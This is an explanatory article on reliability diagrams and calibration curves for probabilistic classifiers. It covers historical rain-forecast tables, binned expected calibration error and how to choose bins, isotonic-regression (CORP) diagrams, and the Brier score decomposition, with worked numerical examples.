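# Reliability diagrams and calibration curves for probabilistic classifiers

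## What a reliability diagram shows

A reliability diagram is a graph that compares predicted probabilities with how often the predicted events occurred. The horizontal axis shows the probability that a forecaster or model gave to an event, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of cases given that probability in which the event occurred. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The idea comes from meteorology, where forecasters wanted to check their rain forecasts. Machine-learning researchers now use it to check classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories such as spam and ordinary mail.

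### Scores and the calibration curve

A probabilistic classifier gives each case a score, written f, as well as or instead of a label. The score is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the classifier assigns to some event, such as rain tomorrow or a message being spam. The outcome, written y, is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A human forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain fits the same description, so much of the theory was developed before anyone applied it to software.

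A single outcome cannot prove a score wrong unless the score is exactly 0 or 1. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, takes two cases that both receive a score of 0.7. The event happens in one, so the score is off by 0.3, and does not happen in the other, so the score is off by 0.7. Neither outcome shows that 0.7 was wrong. But if ten cases all receive 0.7 and the event happens in seven of them, the scores match the observed frequency exactly. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a passage in which the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, once explained its rain forecasts to the public in these terms. A dry day does not make an 80% forecast wrong, but over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

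The calibration curve turns this into a formula. For each score f,

μ(f) = P(Y = 1 | f)

is the probability that the event happens among all the cases to which the classifier gives the score f. A classifier is perfectly calibrated when μ(f) = f for every score it gives. Meteorologists tend to say "reliable" instead, hence the name of the diagram. The definition does not presuppose that each day has a "true" probability of rain. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a statistical paper of 1982, counts this as an advantage: two days with a 30% forecast may have quite different weather maps, and the check needs only the forecasts and the outcomes.

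### Reading the axes

Hallenbeck, an American forecaster, published a table of 123 rain forecasts in 1920. Later authors cite no earlier ancestor of the reliability diagram, and Silva Filho and colleagues reprint the table. Hallenbeck grouped the forecasts into ranges ten percentage points wide and counted the rainy days in each. No forecast fell below 10%.

| Forecast probability of rain | Forecasts | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Point on the diagram |
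|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% | above the diagonal |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% | below |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% | below |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% | above |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% | above |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% | above |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% | above |
| 80–89% | 1 | 1 | 100% | above |
| 90% and over | 1 | 1 | 100% | above |

The diagram has one point for each row, plotted at the middle of the row's forecast range on the horizontal axis and at its observed frequency on the vertical axis. The point for the 40–49% row is at 45% across and 53% up. It is above the diagonal, which means it rained more often than forecast. The point for the 20–29% row is at 25% across and 23% up, a little below the diagonal, so it rained slightly less often than forecast. Between 40% and 79%, the points are seven to eleven percentage points above the diagonal. The last two rows have one forecast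 each, so they provide almost no information.

Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading a reliability diagram horizontally, although people tend to read it vertically and call a point "too low" or "too high". Their reason is that a forecaster can change the score but not the weather. On this reading, a point above the diagonal is too far to the left. The diagram also supplies a correction, since the height of the calibration curve at f is the probability the classifier should have given instead of f. Dawid describes a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on days when it rains only 20% of the time, and suggests that users might best read that "30%" as 20%. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to its seasonal forecasts, applies the same reasoning to an illustrative curve for unusually warm seasons in North America. Where the forecast probability is 65%, the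 observed frequency is closer to 55%. The curve rises, so warm seasons are more frequent when the forecast probability is higher, but it rises less steeply than the diagonal.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated over one range of scores and badly calibrated over another. In 2008 Bickel and Kim checked 14 months of rain probabilities from The Weather Channel at 42 locations. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, while those below 30% and above 90% were not. Overall the forecasts overstated the chance of rain, most of all from April to September. The main reason to draw a reliability diagram is to show where such differences lie, which an average over all the scores would obscure.

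### What "overconfident" means

Whether a curve below the diagonal indicates an overconfident classifier, as many descriptions of reliability diagrams say, depends on what the horizontal axis measures.

A reliability diagram for a classifier with several classes may show top-class confidence on its axis, which is the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts. The event is then that the prediction is correct. If 80% of the predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, the point can only mean that the classifier is overconfident.

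"Overconfident" has two meanings when the score is the probability of an event such as rain. Silva Filho and colleagues call a classifier overconfident when its scores are too extreme and should be pulled towards the middle. Lane calls a classifier "over-confident in the target class" when the event happens less often than the score implies. The two usages agree for high scores but conflict for low ones. For example, if it rains on 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the point lies below the diagonal, so the forecaster is overconfident about rain in Lane's sense. But 30% is nearer the middle than 20%, so in Silva Filho and colleagues' sense the forecaster is underconfident and should have forecast a lower chance of rain.

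Whether forecasts are called overconfident or underconfident can depend on which outcome is treated as the event, so more data would not settle which label is right. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The point for these forecasts lies below the diagonal. If the event is "dry" instead, the same forecasts give a 70% chance to something that happens 80% of the time, and the point lies above the diagonal. Swapping the two outcomes rotates the whole diagram by 180 degrees about its centre. For event probabilities, it is clearer to state whether the scores are too high or too low, and over what range.

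### The diagram as a regression

The calibration curve μ describes all the cases a classifier might meet, but an analyst has only a finite list of scores and their outcomes. Most classifiers give scores on a continuous scale, so few cases share a score, and a frequency computed from a single case is always 0 or 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the probability at a given score can't be calculated exactly from any finite sample. An analyst has to estimate it from cases with similar scores.

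A reliability diagram estimates μ(f), the probability that the event happens among cases with score f. Because the outcome y is either 0 or 1, this probability equals the mean of y given f, which is what a regression of outcomes on scores estimates. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) conclude in *Smooth ECE* that a reliability diagram is a one-dimensional regression, whatever method produced it. The familiar version groups cases into ranges of scores, called bins, and plots the average outcome in each. This is histogram regression, one of the simplest kinds. Other researchers have used isotonic regression (the best-fitting curve that never decreases), kernel smoothing or splines instead. Plots of cumulative differences are an exception because they do not estimate μ at each score.

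A plotted curve differs from the true one partly by chance, which could account for the deviations in Hallenbeck's table. Only two of its rows fall below the diagonal, and one more rainy day in each would put both above it. In the 20–29% row, which has 31 forecasts, that day would raise the observed frequency from 23% to 26%. The points from 40% to 79% are consistently high, but they come from only 50 forecasts. Rain followed 33 of them, while the middles of the ranges imply about 29. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated and the days independent, the count would still vary around 29 with a standard deviation of about 3.4 days, so a surplus of four is unremarkable. The table is compatible with a forecaster who was somewhat too cautious about likely rain, and also with one who was calibrated.

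Lane studies the same issue with a simulation in which the true curve is known. Lane generated 500 cases from this curve, then used ten bins to estimate the curve from those cases. The estimate had approximately the right shape, which is about as much as one can expect from that many cases.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is only one of the things that make a classifier good. Accuracy is the share of cases labelled correctly once a cut-off turns the scores into labels, and it can be modest even when a classifier is calibrated. If ten cases score 0.7 and the event happens in seven of them, a cut-off of 0.5 gives three wrong labels. Discrimination is how well the scores separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. A forecaster who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated but has no discrimination.

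Meteorologists call a property close to discrimination "resolution", and Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in checking forecasts, treat it as independent of reliability. An analyst can correct poor reliability by adjusting the forecast probabilities to match how often the event occurred after past forecasts. This adjustment cannot improve resolution, because two days that received the same forecast still share a forecast afterwards.

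### From rain tables to neural networks

Hallenbeck's forecasts were part of an early attempt to express uncertainty about the weather in numbers. In *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, a US Weather Bureau note, Stallard traces numerical rain probabilities back to 1920, when the office at Roswell, New Mexico, issued them for the Pecos Valley. Stallard argues for numbers because words are unclear. Some forecasters used "chance" to mean a probability of 50%, and others used it for anything under 20%. Numerical forecasts also leave a record that people can check, as Hallenbeck did.

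Numerical rain forecasts became routine much later, when the US National Weather Service adopted them in 1965, according to *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973). Forecasters then produced probabilities every day, which gave researchers far more data than 123 cases. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) drew on American operational and experimental programmes and concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Błasiok and Nakkiran date the move from tables to plots to this period.

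The theory followed within a few years. Dawid imagined an endless sequence of forecasts, collected the days on which the forecast was close to a given value, and plotted the proportion of rainy days against that value to give an "empirical calibration curve". *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a forecaster by two functions: how often the forecaster announces each probability x, and how often it rains when the forecaster does so. The forecaster is well calibrated if the second function equals x for every x the forecaster uses. A reliability diagram shows only the second function. The Met Office plots the first separately, in a "sharpness diagram".

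Machine learning researchers adopted the diagram around the turn of the century. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared the probabilities that different learning methods produce. Naive Bayes, which treats the features of a case as independent of one another, pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Neural networks and bagged trees, which average the votes of many decision trees, gave well-calibrated probabilities. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that newer and larger neural networks were no longer well calibrated, and their paper prompted a surge of work on calibration. Their diagrams also changed what the axes mean by plotting accuracy against top-class confidence, so a well-calibrated network that makes 100 predictions at 0.8 should get 80 of them right.

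"Reliability curve", "reliability plot" and "calibration plot" usually mean the same thing as "reliability diagram". Some authors use "calibration curve" for the unknown true function, while others use it for the estimate. In regression, "reliability diagram" can also mean a different plot, which compares the stated coverage of prediction intervals with the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Murphy and Winkler made this comparison in 1973 and found that 73% of observed temperatures fell inside forecasters' 75% intervals.

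The diagram's construction changed little as it was applied to new subjects. Guo and colleagues divided the scores into ranges of equal width and computed one frequency for each range, as Hallenbeck had done with the rain forecasts of 1920.

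## Building the diagram with bins

The standard procedure for drawing a reliability diagram starts with a list of cases, each with a score and an outcome. It has five steps.

1. Sort the cases by score.
2. Divide the range of scores into bins. Equal-width bins all cover the same range, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. Equal-count bins all hold the same number of cases, so they are narrow where scores are common and wide where they are rare.
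3. For each bin, compute the mean score and the event frequency, which is the share of its cases in which the event happened.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the event frequency on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal for comparison.
5. Under the diagram, add a histogram that shows how many cases each bin holds.

Without a histogram of bin counts, a point looks the same whether it stands for three cases or three thousand. Suppose two classifiers each have two points, at (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.6). The first classifier's scores are off by 0.02 on average if nine tenths of its cases are in the lower bin, while the second's are off by 0.18 if nine tenths of its cases are in the upper bin. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the main problems with reliability diagrams, since most plots don't show bin size. Some authors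 write the number of cases next to each point or draw larger markers for fuller bins.

### Binned ECE

The vertical distance between a point and the diagonal is the gap for that bin. Binned ECE, the expected calibration error computed from bins, averages the gaps and weights each one by the bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |ȳ_b − f̄_b|

Here n is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, ȳ_b is the event frequency in that bin and f̄_b is its mean score. A value of 0.05 means that event frequencies and mean scores differ by five percentage points on average. Silva Filho and colleagues read the E in ECE as "estimated", because the quantity comes from a finite sample. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) does the same, but also squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to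 large gaps. Some papers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. A single case alone in its bin can determine it.

The formula has a second form that explains much of the behaviour of binned diagrams. Multiplying a bin's gap by the number of its cases gives the sum of y − f over those cases, apart from the sign. So

ECE = (1/n) · Σ_b |Σ_{i in b} (y_i − f_i)|

Each case has an error y − f, which is positive if the event happened and negative if it did not. Errors can cancel only within a bin, because the formula takes absolute values before it adds the bins together. The choice of bins therefore determines which errors can cancel.

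### Mean scores and midpoints

Many older plots put each point at the middle of its bin, and some tools still do. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a plotting tool from the US weather and ocean agency, groups forecasts into 10% intervals and plots them at the midpoints 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The midpoint is the only option for a table that does not list the individual forecasts, such as Hallenbeck's 1920 table of rain forecasts. When the scores are available, using the midpoint can create false gaps between the points and the diagonal or hide real ones.

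Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate both faults with two bins, split at 0.5. In their first example, a classifier gives a score of 0 to four cases, one of which is positive, and a score of 1 to four others, three of which are positive. The event frequencies, 0.25 and 0.75, equal the bin midpoints, so a midpoint plot puts both points on the diagonal even though the scores are off by 0.25 in each bin. In the second example, a classifier gives 0 to a negative case and 1 to a positive case. Its scores are perfect, but a midpoint plot puts the points at (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 1), well away from the diagonal. This false gap can be as large as half the width of a bin, and plotting each point at its bin's mean score removes it.

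Bar charts can also misrepresent a bin's calibration gap because they don't show its mean score. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...*, describe a bar for the scores from 0 to 0.1 with a height of 0.08. The mean score in the bin is 0.02, so the gap is 0.06, but a reader who measures from the middle of the bar sees a gap of 0.03. A perfectly calibrated classifier with a mean score of 0.08 in that bin would have an identical bar. They propose a "tilted-roof" diagram, in which the top of each bar slopes upward at 45 degrees and passes through the point for the mean score. Because the top is parallel to the diagonal, the vertical distance between them equals the bin's gap wherever the reader measures it.

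### Eight forecasts, several diagrams

Flach and Perello Nieto's University of Bristol tutorial, *Classifier Calibration*, uses eight rain forecasts that a reader can check by hand.

| Score f | Outcome y | Error y − f |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |

With two, four or eight bins, equal-width and equal-count binning put the same forecasts together, so the two methods agree.

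| Number of bins | Mean scores | Event frequencies | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.65, 0.85 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.15 |
| 8 | the eight scores | the eight outcomes | 0.30 |

With two bins, the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. It rained after one of the four forecasts below 0.5, whose mean is 0.25, and after three of the four above 0.5, whose mean is 0.75. The errors in the lower bin (−0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and +0.6) add up to zero. With four bins, the +0.6 is averaged only with the −0.3, and every bin has a gap of 0.15 between its mean forecast and the observed frequency of rain. With eight bins, each forecast has its own bin, so no errors cancel. The binned ECE is then the average absolute error, and the curve jumps between 0 and 1.

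Eight cases are far too few to show which diagram is closest to the truth. The two-bin diagram may be right, since a calibrated forecaster could easily produce these outcomes. But it would look the same for a miscalibrated forecaster whose errors at 0.1 and 0.4 offset each other.

One way to limit the cancelling is to compare each individual score with the event frequency of its bin. Roelofs and colleagues call this the label-binned calibration error and show that it is never smaller than binned ECE. For the eight forecasts it is 0.10 with two bins and, as before, 0.15 with four and 0.30 with eight. This method removes the misleading zero, but the result still depends on the bins.

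Even with the number of bins fixed, the diagram depends on where the edges fall. Flach and Perello Nieto cut the same scores at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.85, which also makes four bins, but with two, two, three and one forecasts in them. The binned ECE is then 0.10 instead of 0.15. With five equal-width bins, the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 lie exactly on the edges. Silva Filho and colleagues put a score on an edge into the lower bin, while Kängsepp and colleagues put it into the upper one. The middle bin therefore contains only the dry day with a score of 0.6 under the first convention, giving an event frequency of 0, and only the rainy day with a score of 0.4 under the second, giving an event frequency of 1. The binned ECE is 0.225 under both conventions, although the curves are very different.

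Hallenbeck's table gives a larger example of the cancelling. Treating each forecast as the midpoint of its range gives a binned ECE of 0.049 for his ten ranges. Merging neighbouring ranges into five bins leaves the ECE unchanged, because the ranges in each merged pair lie on the same side of the diagonal. Merging further into two bins lowers it to 0.032. The lower bin combines ranges above the diagonal with ranges below it, so its mean forecast is 28% and rain fell on 29% of the days. In the upper bin, the forecasts are still about eight percentage points too low.

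Both examples illustrate a general rule that splitting a bin never lowers binned ECE, because errors that cancelled within the bin may no longer cancel. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) reports the same pattern in 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The paper measures reliability as the weighted average of the squared gaps. This was zero with one bin, because the average forecast matched the overall frequency, and it grew with two, five and ten bins. Such increases come partly from real miscalibration that wide bins hide and partly from noise, which narrow bins average out less and which tends to inflate binned ECE in small samples.

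### Rain at Niamey

Real forecasts can be just as sensitive. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. The published paper reports 92 forecasts, one for each day, while the preprint, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), reports 86. One set was a statistically corrected version of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system runs 52 versions of a weather model. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew its reliability diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different pictures. The ten-bin diagram has a sharp upward spike at a score of about 0.25, which they attribute to a bin containing few forecasts.

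One extra bin can change the curve so much because it moves the bin edges and each bin holds few forecasts. With ten bins, the average bin holds about nine forecasts, so one more rainy day changes its event frequency by 11 percentage points. The bin that contains the score 0.25 runs from 0.22 to 0.33 with nine bins, from 0.20 to 0.30 with ten and from 0.18 to 0.27 with eleven, and each change adds a few days and drops a few others. Dimitriadis and colleagues report similar instabilities in geophysical, social science and economic data, and note that they can occur in large datasets too.

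Equal-count bins prevent any bin from being nearly empty, but Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the instability remains, usually because several cases share the same score at the boundary between two bins. Such ties are common. Human forecasters tend to round to the nearest 10%, and the share of 52 model runs that predict rain can take only 53 values, so 92 uncorrected forecasts must contain repeats.

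In an earlier version of the Bristol example, tied scores make the equal-count diagram ambiguous. The eight scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, with the same outcomes as before, so it rained after two of the three forecasts of 0.7. Four equal-count bins hold two forecasts each, so two of the 0.7s go into the third bin and one joins the 0.9 in the fourth. The scores don't determine which one, so the choice may depend on the order of the rows in a file. If the dry day is in the third bin, the event frequencies in the third and fourth bins are 0.5 and 1, the curve rises, and the binned ECE is 0.15. If the dry day is in the fourth bin, the frequencies are 1 and 0.5, the curve falls, and the binned ECE is 0.20. Keeping the three tied forecasts together gives a binned ECE of 0.075, but then the bins no longer hold equal counts.

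Equal-width and equal-count bins can also give conflicting results. When Xenopoulos and colleagues plot one model both ways, it appears well calibrated in the equal-count diagram but miscalibrated for scores between 0.5 and 0.9 in the equal-width diagram.

### How many bins

Wider bins reduce noise but blur the curve, so the best width depends on the amount of data. If n cases are divided into m equal-count bins, each bin holds n/m cases.

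A bin's event frequency is noisy because its outcomes are random. If the event has probability p, one outcome has variance p(1 − p), so the bin's event frequency, which averages n/m independent outcomes, has variance p(1 − p) · m/n.

Binning introduces bias because each bar has one height for all the scores in its bin, while the calibration curve μ(f) changes across the bin. The bar's expected height is the average of μ over the bin, which differs from μ at any score in the bin by at most about the slope of the curve times the width of the bin. With m bins, the widths shrink like 1/m, so the squared bias shrinks like 1/m².

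The mean squared error is the sum of the two:

error ≈ a · m/n + b/m²

where a and b depend on the classifier. More bins increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m³ = 2bn/a, so the best number of bins grows like n^(1/3), and the error that remains shrinks like n^(−2/3). If m grows faster than this, the variance dominates, and if it grows more slowly, the bias does.

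The constants are easy to find for a calibrated classifier whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of an outcome, averaged over all the scores, is 1/6, so a = 1/6. Each bar has width 1/m and a flat top that crosses the diagonal in the middle, which gives an average squared distance of 1/(12m²), so b = 1/12. The formula then reduces to m³ = n, which gives about 10 bins for a thousand cases, 20 for 8,000 and 100 for a million. The typical error is about 0.05 with a thousand cases and 0.005 with a million. The constants differ for other classifiers, and a steeper curve needs more bins than a flat one.

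Most published diagrams use a fixed number of bins. By the same calculation, more data then reduces the variance towards zero but leaves the bias unchanged, because the bins do not get narrower. In the simple case, ten bins leave a typical error of about 0.03 however many cases there are. Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that a diagram with a fixed number of bins is in general inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the true curve even with unlimited data. It converges instead to the average of the true curve over each bin.

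The bias is smaller for a point plotted at the mean score than for a whole bar, because where the curve is straight, the point given by the average score and average probability lies exactly on it. A forecaster who uses only a few distinct scores, such as multiples of 10%, avoids the bias if each score has its own bin. The error then shrinks faster, like 1/n.

Equal-width bins do worse in this analysis when the scores are unevenly spread, because the bin with the fewest scores determines how large the error can be. Silva Filho and colleagues note that equal-count bins have the advantage of giving every point on the diagram the same weight. But Lane points out that some equal-count bins can be very wide, so the diagram cannot show how the curve varies inside them.

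### Rules for choosing the number

The n^(1/3) result gives the rate at which the number of bins should grow, but not the right number for a particular classifier, because the constants depend on the unknown curve. Roelofs and colleagues simulated scores modelled on those of a neural network for classifying images. The number of bins that estimated the calibration error with the least bias rose with the sample size, but it also varied with the type of bin, the spread of the scores and the shape of the true curve. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to choose the number from the data.

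Roelofs and colleagues suggest a "monotone sweep". The analyst starts with two equal-count bins and adds one bin at a time until the event frequency falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the previous number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues reason that a sensible classifier's true calibration curve should not fall, so a fall in the diagram is probably noise. Their theoretical argument for this is that training a classifier to maximise the likelihood of its data leads to a rising curve, given unlimited data.

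For the eight forecasts, two, three and four bins all pass the test. With four bins, the event frequencies are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which never decrease. Eight does not divide evenly by five, so the result for five bins depends on which bins take the extra cases. Bins of sizes 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 pass, and the sweep then stops at six if the leftover cases again go to the first bins. Bins of sizes 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2 fail, so the sweep ends at four. The binned ECE is 0.15 either way, which is reassuring, but the rule still leaves the analyst some discretion over how to assign the extra cases.

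Kängsepp and colleagues instead use cross-validation, a standard way of tuning a model on data held back from fitting. They split the cases into several parts and set one aside. For each candidate number of bins, they build the diagram from the other parts and measure the squared distance between the tilted tops of the bars and the outcomes in the part set aside. They repeat this for every part and choose the number of bins with the lowest average, preferring fewer bins when the difference is under 0.1%. This works because reducing the bars' expected squared distance from the true curve reduces the expected squared error on the part set aside by the same amount. On a synthetic set of 3,000 cases, the method selected 14 equal-width bins, which Lane takes as a sign that the customary 10, 15 or 20 are reasonable. The cube root of 3,000 is also about 14, so the custom may suit samples of a few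 thousand and be a poor guide for samples of a hundred or a million.

To compare such rules, Kängsepp and colleagues needed to know each classifier's true calibration curve almost exactly, so they estimated it from a million images in a synthetic set of five million. They then drew diagrams from much smaller samples, using scores already adjusted to be close to calibrated. The table shows the average distance between each diagram and the true curve.

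| Cases in the sample | 15 equal-count bins | Monotone sweep | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0133 | 0.0114 | 0.0115 |
| 3,000 | 0.0085 | 0.0076 | 0.0082 |
| 10,000 | 0.0066 | 0.0068 | 0.0059 |

In small samples, the sweep and cross-validation both give less error than a fixed 15 bins, about a seventh less with 1,000 cases. With 10,000 cases, cross-validation is still better than 15 bins, but the sweep is slightly worse. Most of the error remains with either rule.

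The choice of binning method can matter more when people use binned ECE to make decisions. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods for correcting the scores of ten image classifiers, and estimated which was best for each classifier by fitting smooth curves to the data. Binned ECE with 15 equal-width bins led to the same choice for three classifiers, and the monotone sweep did for seven. Ten classifiers are a small sample, and the fitted curves are themselves estimates, but the gap suggests that careless binning can lead to a worse correction.

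### Defaults in software and practice

Most diagrams still use a number of bins chosen in advance. Roelofs and colleagues describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular setting in the research literature. The code in Flach and Perello Nieto's tutorial uses ten equal-width bins by default. It also has a slider that changes the number from 1 to 100, so a reader can see how the binned ECE changes for the same 100 simulated forecasts. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the user sets the number of bins and chooses either the "uniform" strategy (equal widths) or the "quantile" strategy (equal counts). The examples in *Reliability diagram*, a guide to the Python package calzone, use 15 bins and plot each one at its mean score.

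Bins can be irregular. Stephenson and colleagues report that the European Centre issued its seasonal temperature forecasts in seven unequal categories, with edges at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They regard binning as a crude form of smoothing, but say it simplifies forecasts for users, makes the curve more stable and avoids categories that forecasters rarely use. If users receive only the category, they can act only on that, so the same bins are the natural choice for the diagram.

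When forecast probabilities do not already fall into categories, the bins are a matter of convention. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) note that researchers had long known binning to be a source of ambiguity, citing Murphy and Winkler (1977). Dimitriadis and colleagues (2021) described the alternatives proposed until then as elaborate, short on theoretical justification and prone to the same instabilities as binning, and reported that practitioners had not adopted them.

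## Curves fitted by isotonic regression

Dimitriadis and colleagues reported the unstable Niamey diagrams and, in the same paper, proposed a replacement whose bins come from the data. It assumes only that the event never becomes less likely as the score rises. They estimate the calibration curve by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases, and call the result a CORP reliability diagram. CORP stands for "consistent", "optimally binned", "reproducible" and "PAV", the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm that computes the curve.

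### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

Isotonic regression gives each case a fitted value m. The fitted values may not fall as the scores rise. Among all the values that obey this rule, the method picks those with the smallest sum of squared errors:

Σ_i (y_i − m_i)²

The PAV algorithm finds them by merging neighbours that are out of order.

1. Sort the cases by score. Cases with the same score form one group, and the group's value is its event frequency.
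2. Go through the groups from the lowest score upwards. If a group has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and use the event frequency of the merged group.
3. Compare the merged group with the group before it, and merge again if they are out of order.
4. Stop when no group has a higher value than the one after it.

The outcomes of the eight rain forecasts, in order of score, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Only one pair is out of order, because it rained after the forecast of 0.4 and stayed dry after the forecast of 0.6. The algorithm pools these two days and gives both the value 0.5, since it rained on one of the two. The values before this pair are all 0 and those after it are all 1, so nothing else needs merging. The fitted values are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.

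Pooling to the average gives the smallest squared error the rule allows. Let a be the fitted value at 0.4 and b the one at 0.6. The squared errors of these two cases add up to (1 − a)² + b². This sum is zero when a = 1 and b = 0, but the curve would then fall, which the rule forbids. The best permitted choice has a = b, and (1 − a)² + a² is smallest at a = 0.5.

One merger can lead to another. If the dry day had come after the forecast of 0.7 instead of 0.6, the algorithm would first pool the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 and give both the value 0.5. The rainy day at 0.4 has the value 1, which is higher than 0.5, so the algorithm would then pool all three and give them the value 2/3.

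The algorithm groups tied scores at the start, so the order of the rows in the file makes no difference. In the earlier version of the Bristol example, equal-count bins had to split three forecasts of 0.7 arbitrarily. The event frequencies at that example's four distinct scores are 0, 0.5, 2/3 and 1, which already rise, so the algorithm doesn't merge any of them.

### Flat stretches as bins

A CORP diagram plots each fitted value against its score and joins the points with straight lines. For the eight forecasts, the curve stays at 0 up to a score of 0.3, rises to 0.5 at 0.4, is flat until 0.6, rises to 1 at 0.7 and stays there. Each flat stretch works as a bin, and its height is the event frequency of the cases in it. Isotonic regression groups the eight forecasts into bins of three, two and three cases without anyone choosing the number of bins or their edges.

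For the uncorrected forecasts at Niamey, the algorithm put the days when 9 to 20 of the 52 model runs predicted rain into one bin, and the days when 21 to 42 did into another. It rained on 12.5% of the days in the first bin and 48% of those in the second. Forecasts of 40% and 81%, the ends of the second bin, therefore both had a fitted probability of 48%. Long flat stretches like this indicate that the forecasts do little to separate rainy days from dry ones within that range.

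The first three letters of the acronym stand for properties of the curve. "Consistent" means that, unlike a diagram with a fixed number of bins, the curve approaches the true calibration curve as the sample grows, provided the true curve never decreases.

"Optimally binned" means that no other nondecreasing set of values fits the observed outcomes better. Replacing each of the eight scores with the event frequency of its bin gives a mean squared error of 0.1875 with two equal-width bins, 0.125 with four, and 0.0625 with the PAV bins. Eight bins would reduce the error to zero, but the curve would fall from 1 to 0 between the scores 0.4 and 0.6. The PAV values are also optimal under every other proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a penalty for probability forecasts that is lowest on average when the forecaster states the true probability.

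"Reproducible" means that the method has no settings, so two analysts with the same data get the same curve. At Niamey, one curve replaces the three conflicting diagrams drawn with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Drawing the curve still involves some conventions. For example, the software by Dimitriadis and colleagues by default plots dots if all distinct scores are at least 0.01 apart and flat segments otherwise, but this does not change the fitted values.

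### Splitting the Brier score

One can also use the fitted values to split the Brier score, a measure of overall forecast quality, into parts. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule equal to the average of (f − y)², the squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare the Brier score of the original forecasts with the Brier scores of the recalibrated forecasts, which are the PAV values, and of a constant forecast equal to the overall event frequency.

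| Forecasts for the eight days | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original: the forecaster's own eight scores | 0.125 |
| Recalibrated: 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0625 |
| Constant: 0.5 every day | 0.25 |

Miscalibration (MCB) is the original Brier score minus the recalibrated one, 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. Discrimination (DSC) is the constant forecast's Brier score minus the recalibrated one, 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875. Uncertainty (UNC) is the constant forecast's Brier score, 0.25, which depends only on the outcomes. The three combine to give the original Brier score exactly:

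Brier score = MCB − DSC + UNC

0.125 = 0.0625 − 0.1875 + 0.25

MCB and DSC are never negative, because the PAV values fit at least as well as any other nondecreasing set of values, including the original scores and a constant. With PAV, these guarantees hold for every proper scoring rule, but Dimitriadis and colleagues show that they can fail with other methods of recalibration. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its decomposition for the eight forecasts is 0.400 = 0.227 − 0.520 + 0.693. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and in a later paper Dimitriadis and colleagues report a forecast whose MCB is infinite for that reason.

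DSC depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Squaring all eight scores would lower every forecast, but the PAV algorithm would still receive the same outcomes in the same order, so DSC would stay at 0.1875 and only MCB would change.

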